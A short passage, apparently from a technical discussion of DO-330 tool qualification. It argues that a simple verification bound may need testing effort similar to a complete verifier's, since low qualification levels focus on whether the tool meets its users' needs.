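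The saving may also be smaller than the length of the code suggests. DO-330 has five qualification levels, and verification tools usually fall under the two least demanding. At the lowest level, the evidence mostly concerns whether the tool does what its users need, rather than how its developers designed it. A complete verifier and a simple bound would then need similar tests, including inputs on thresholds, tied scores and models with known violations.
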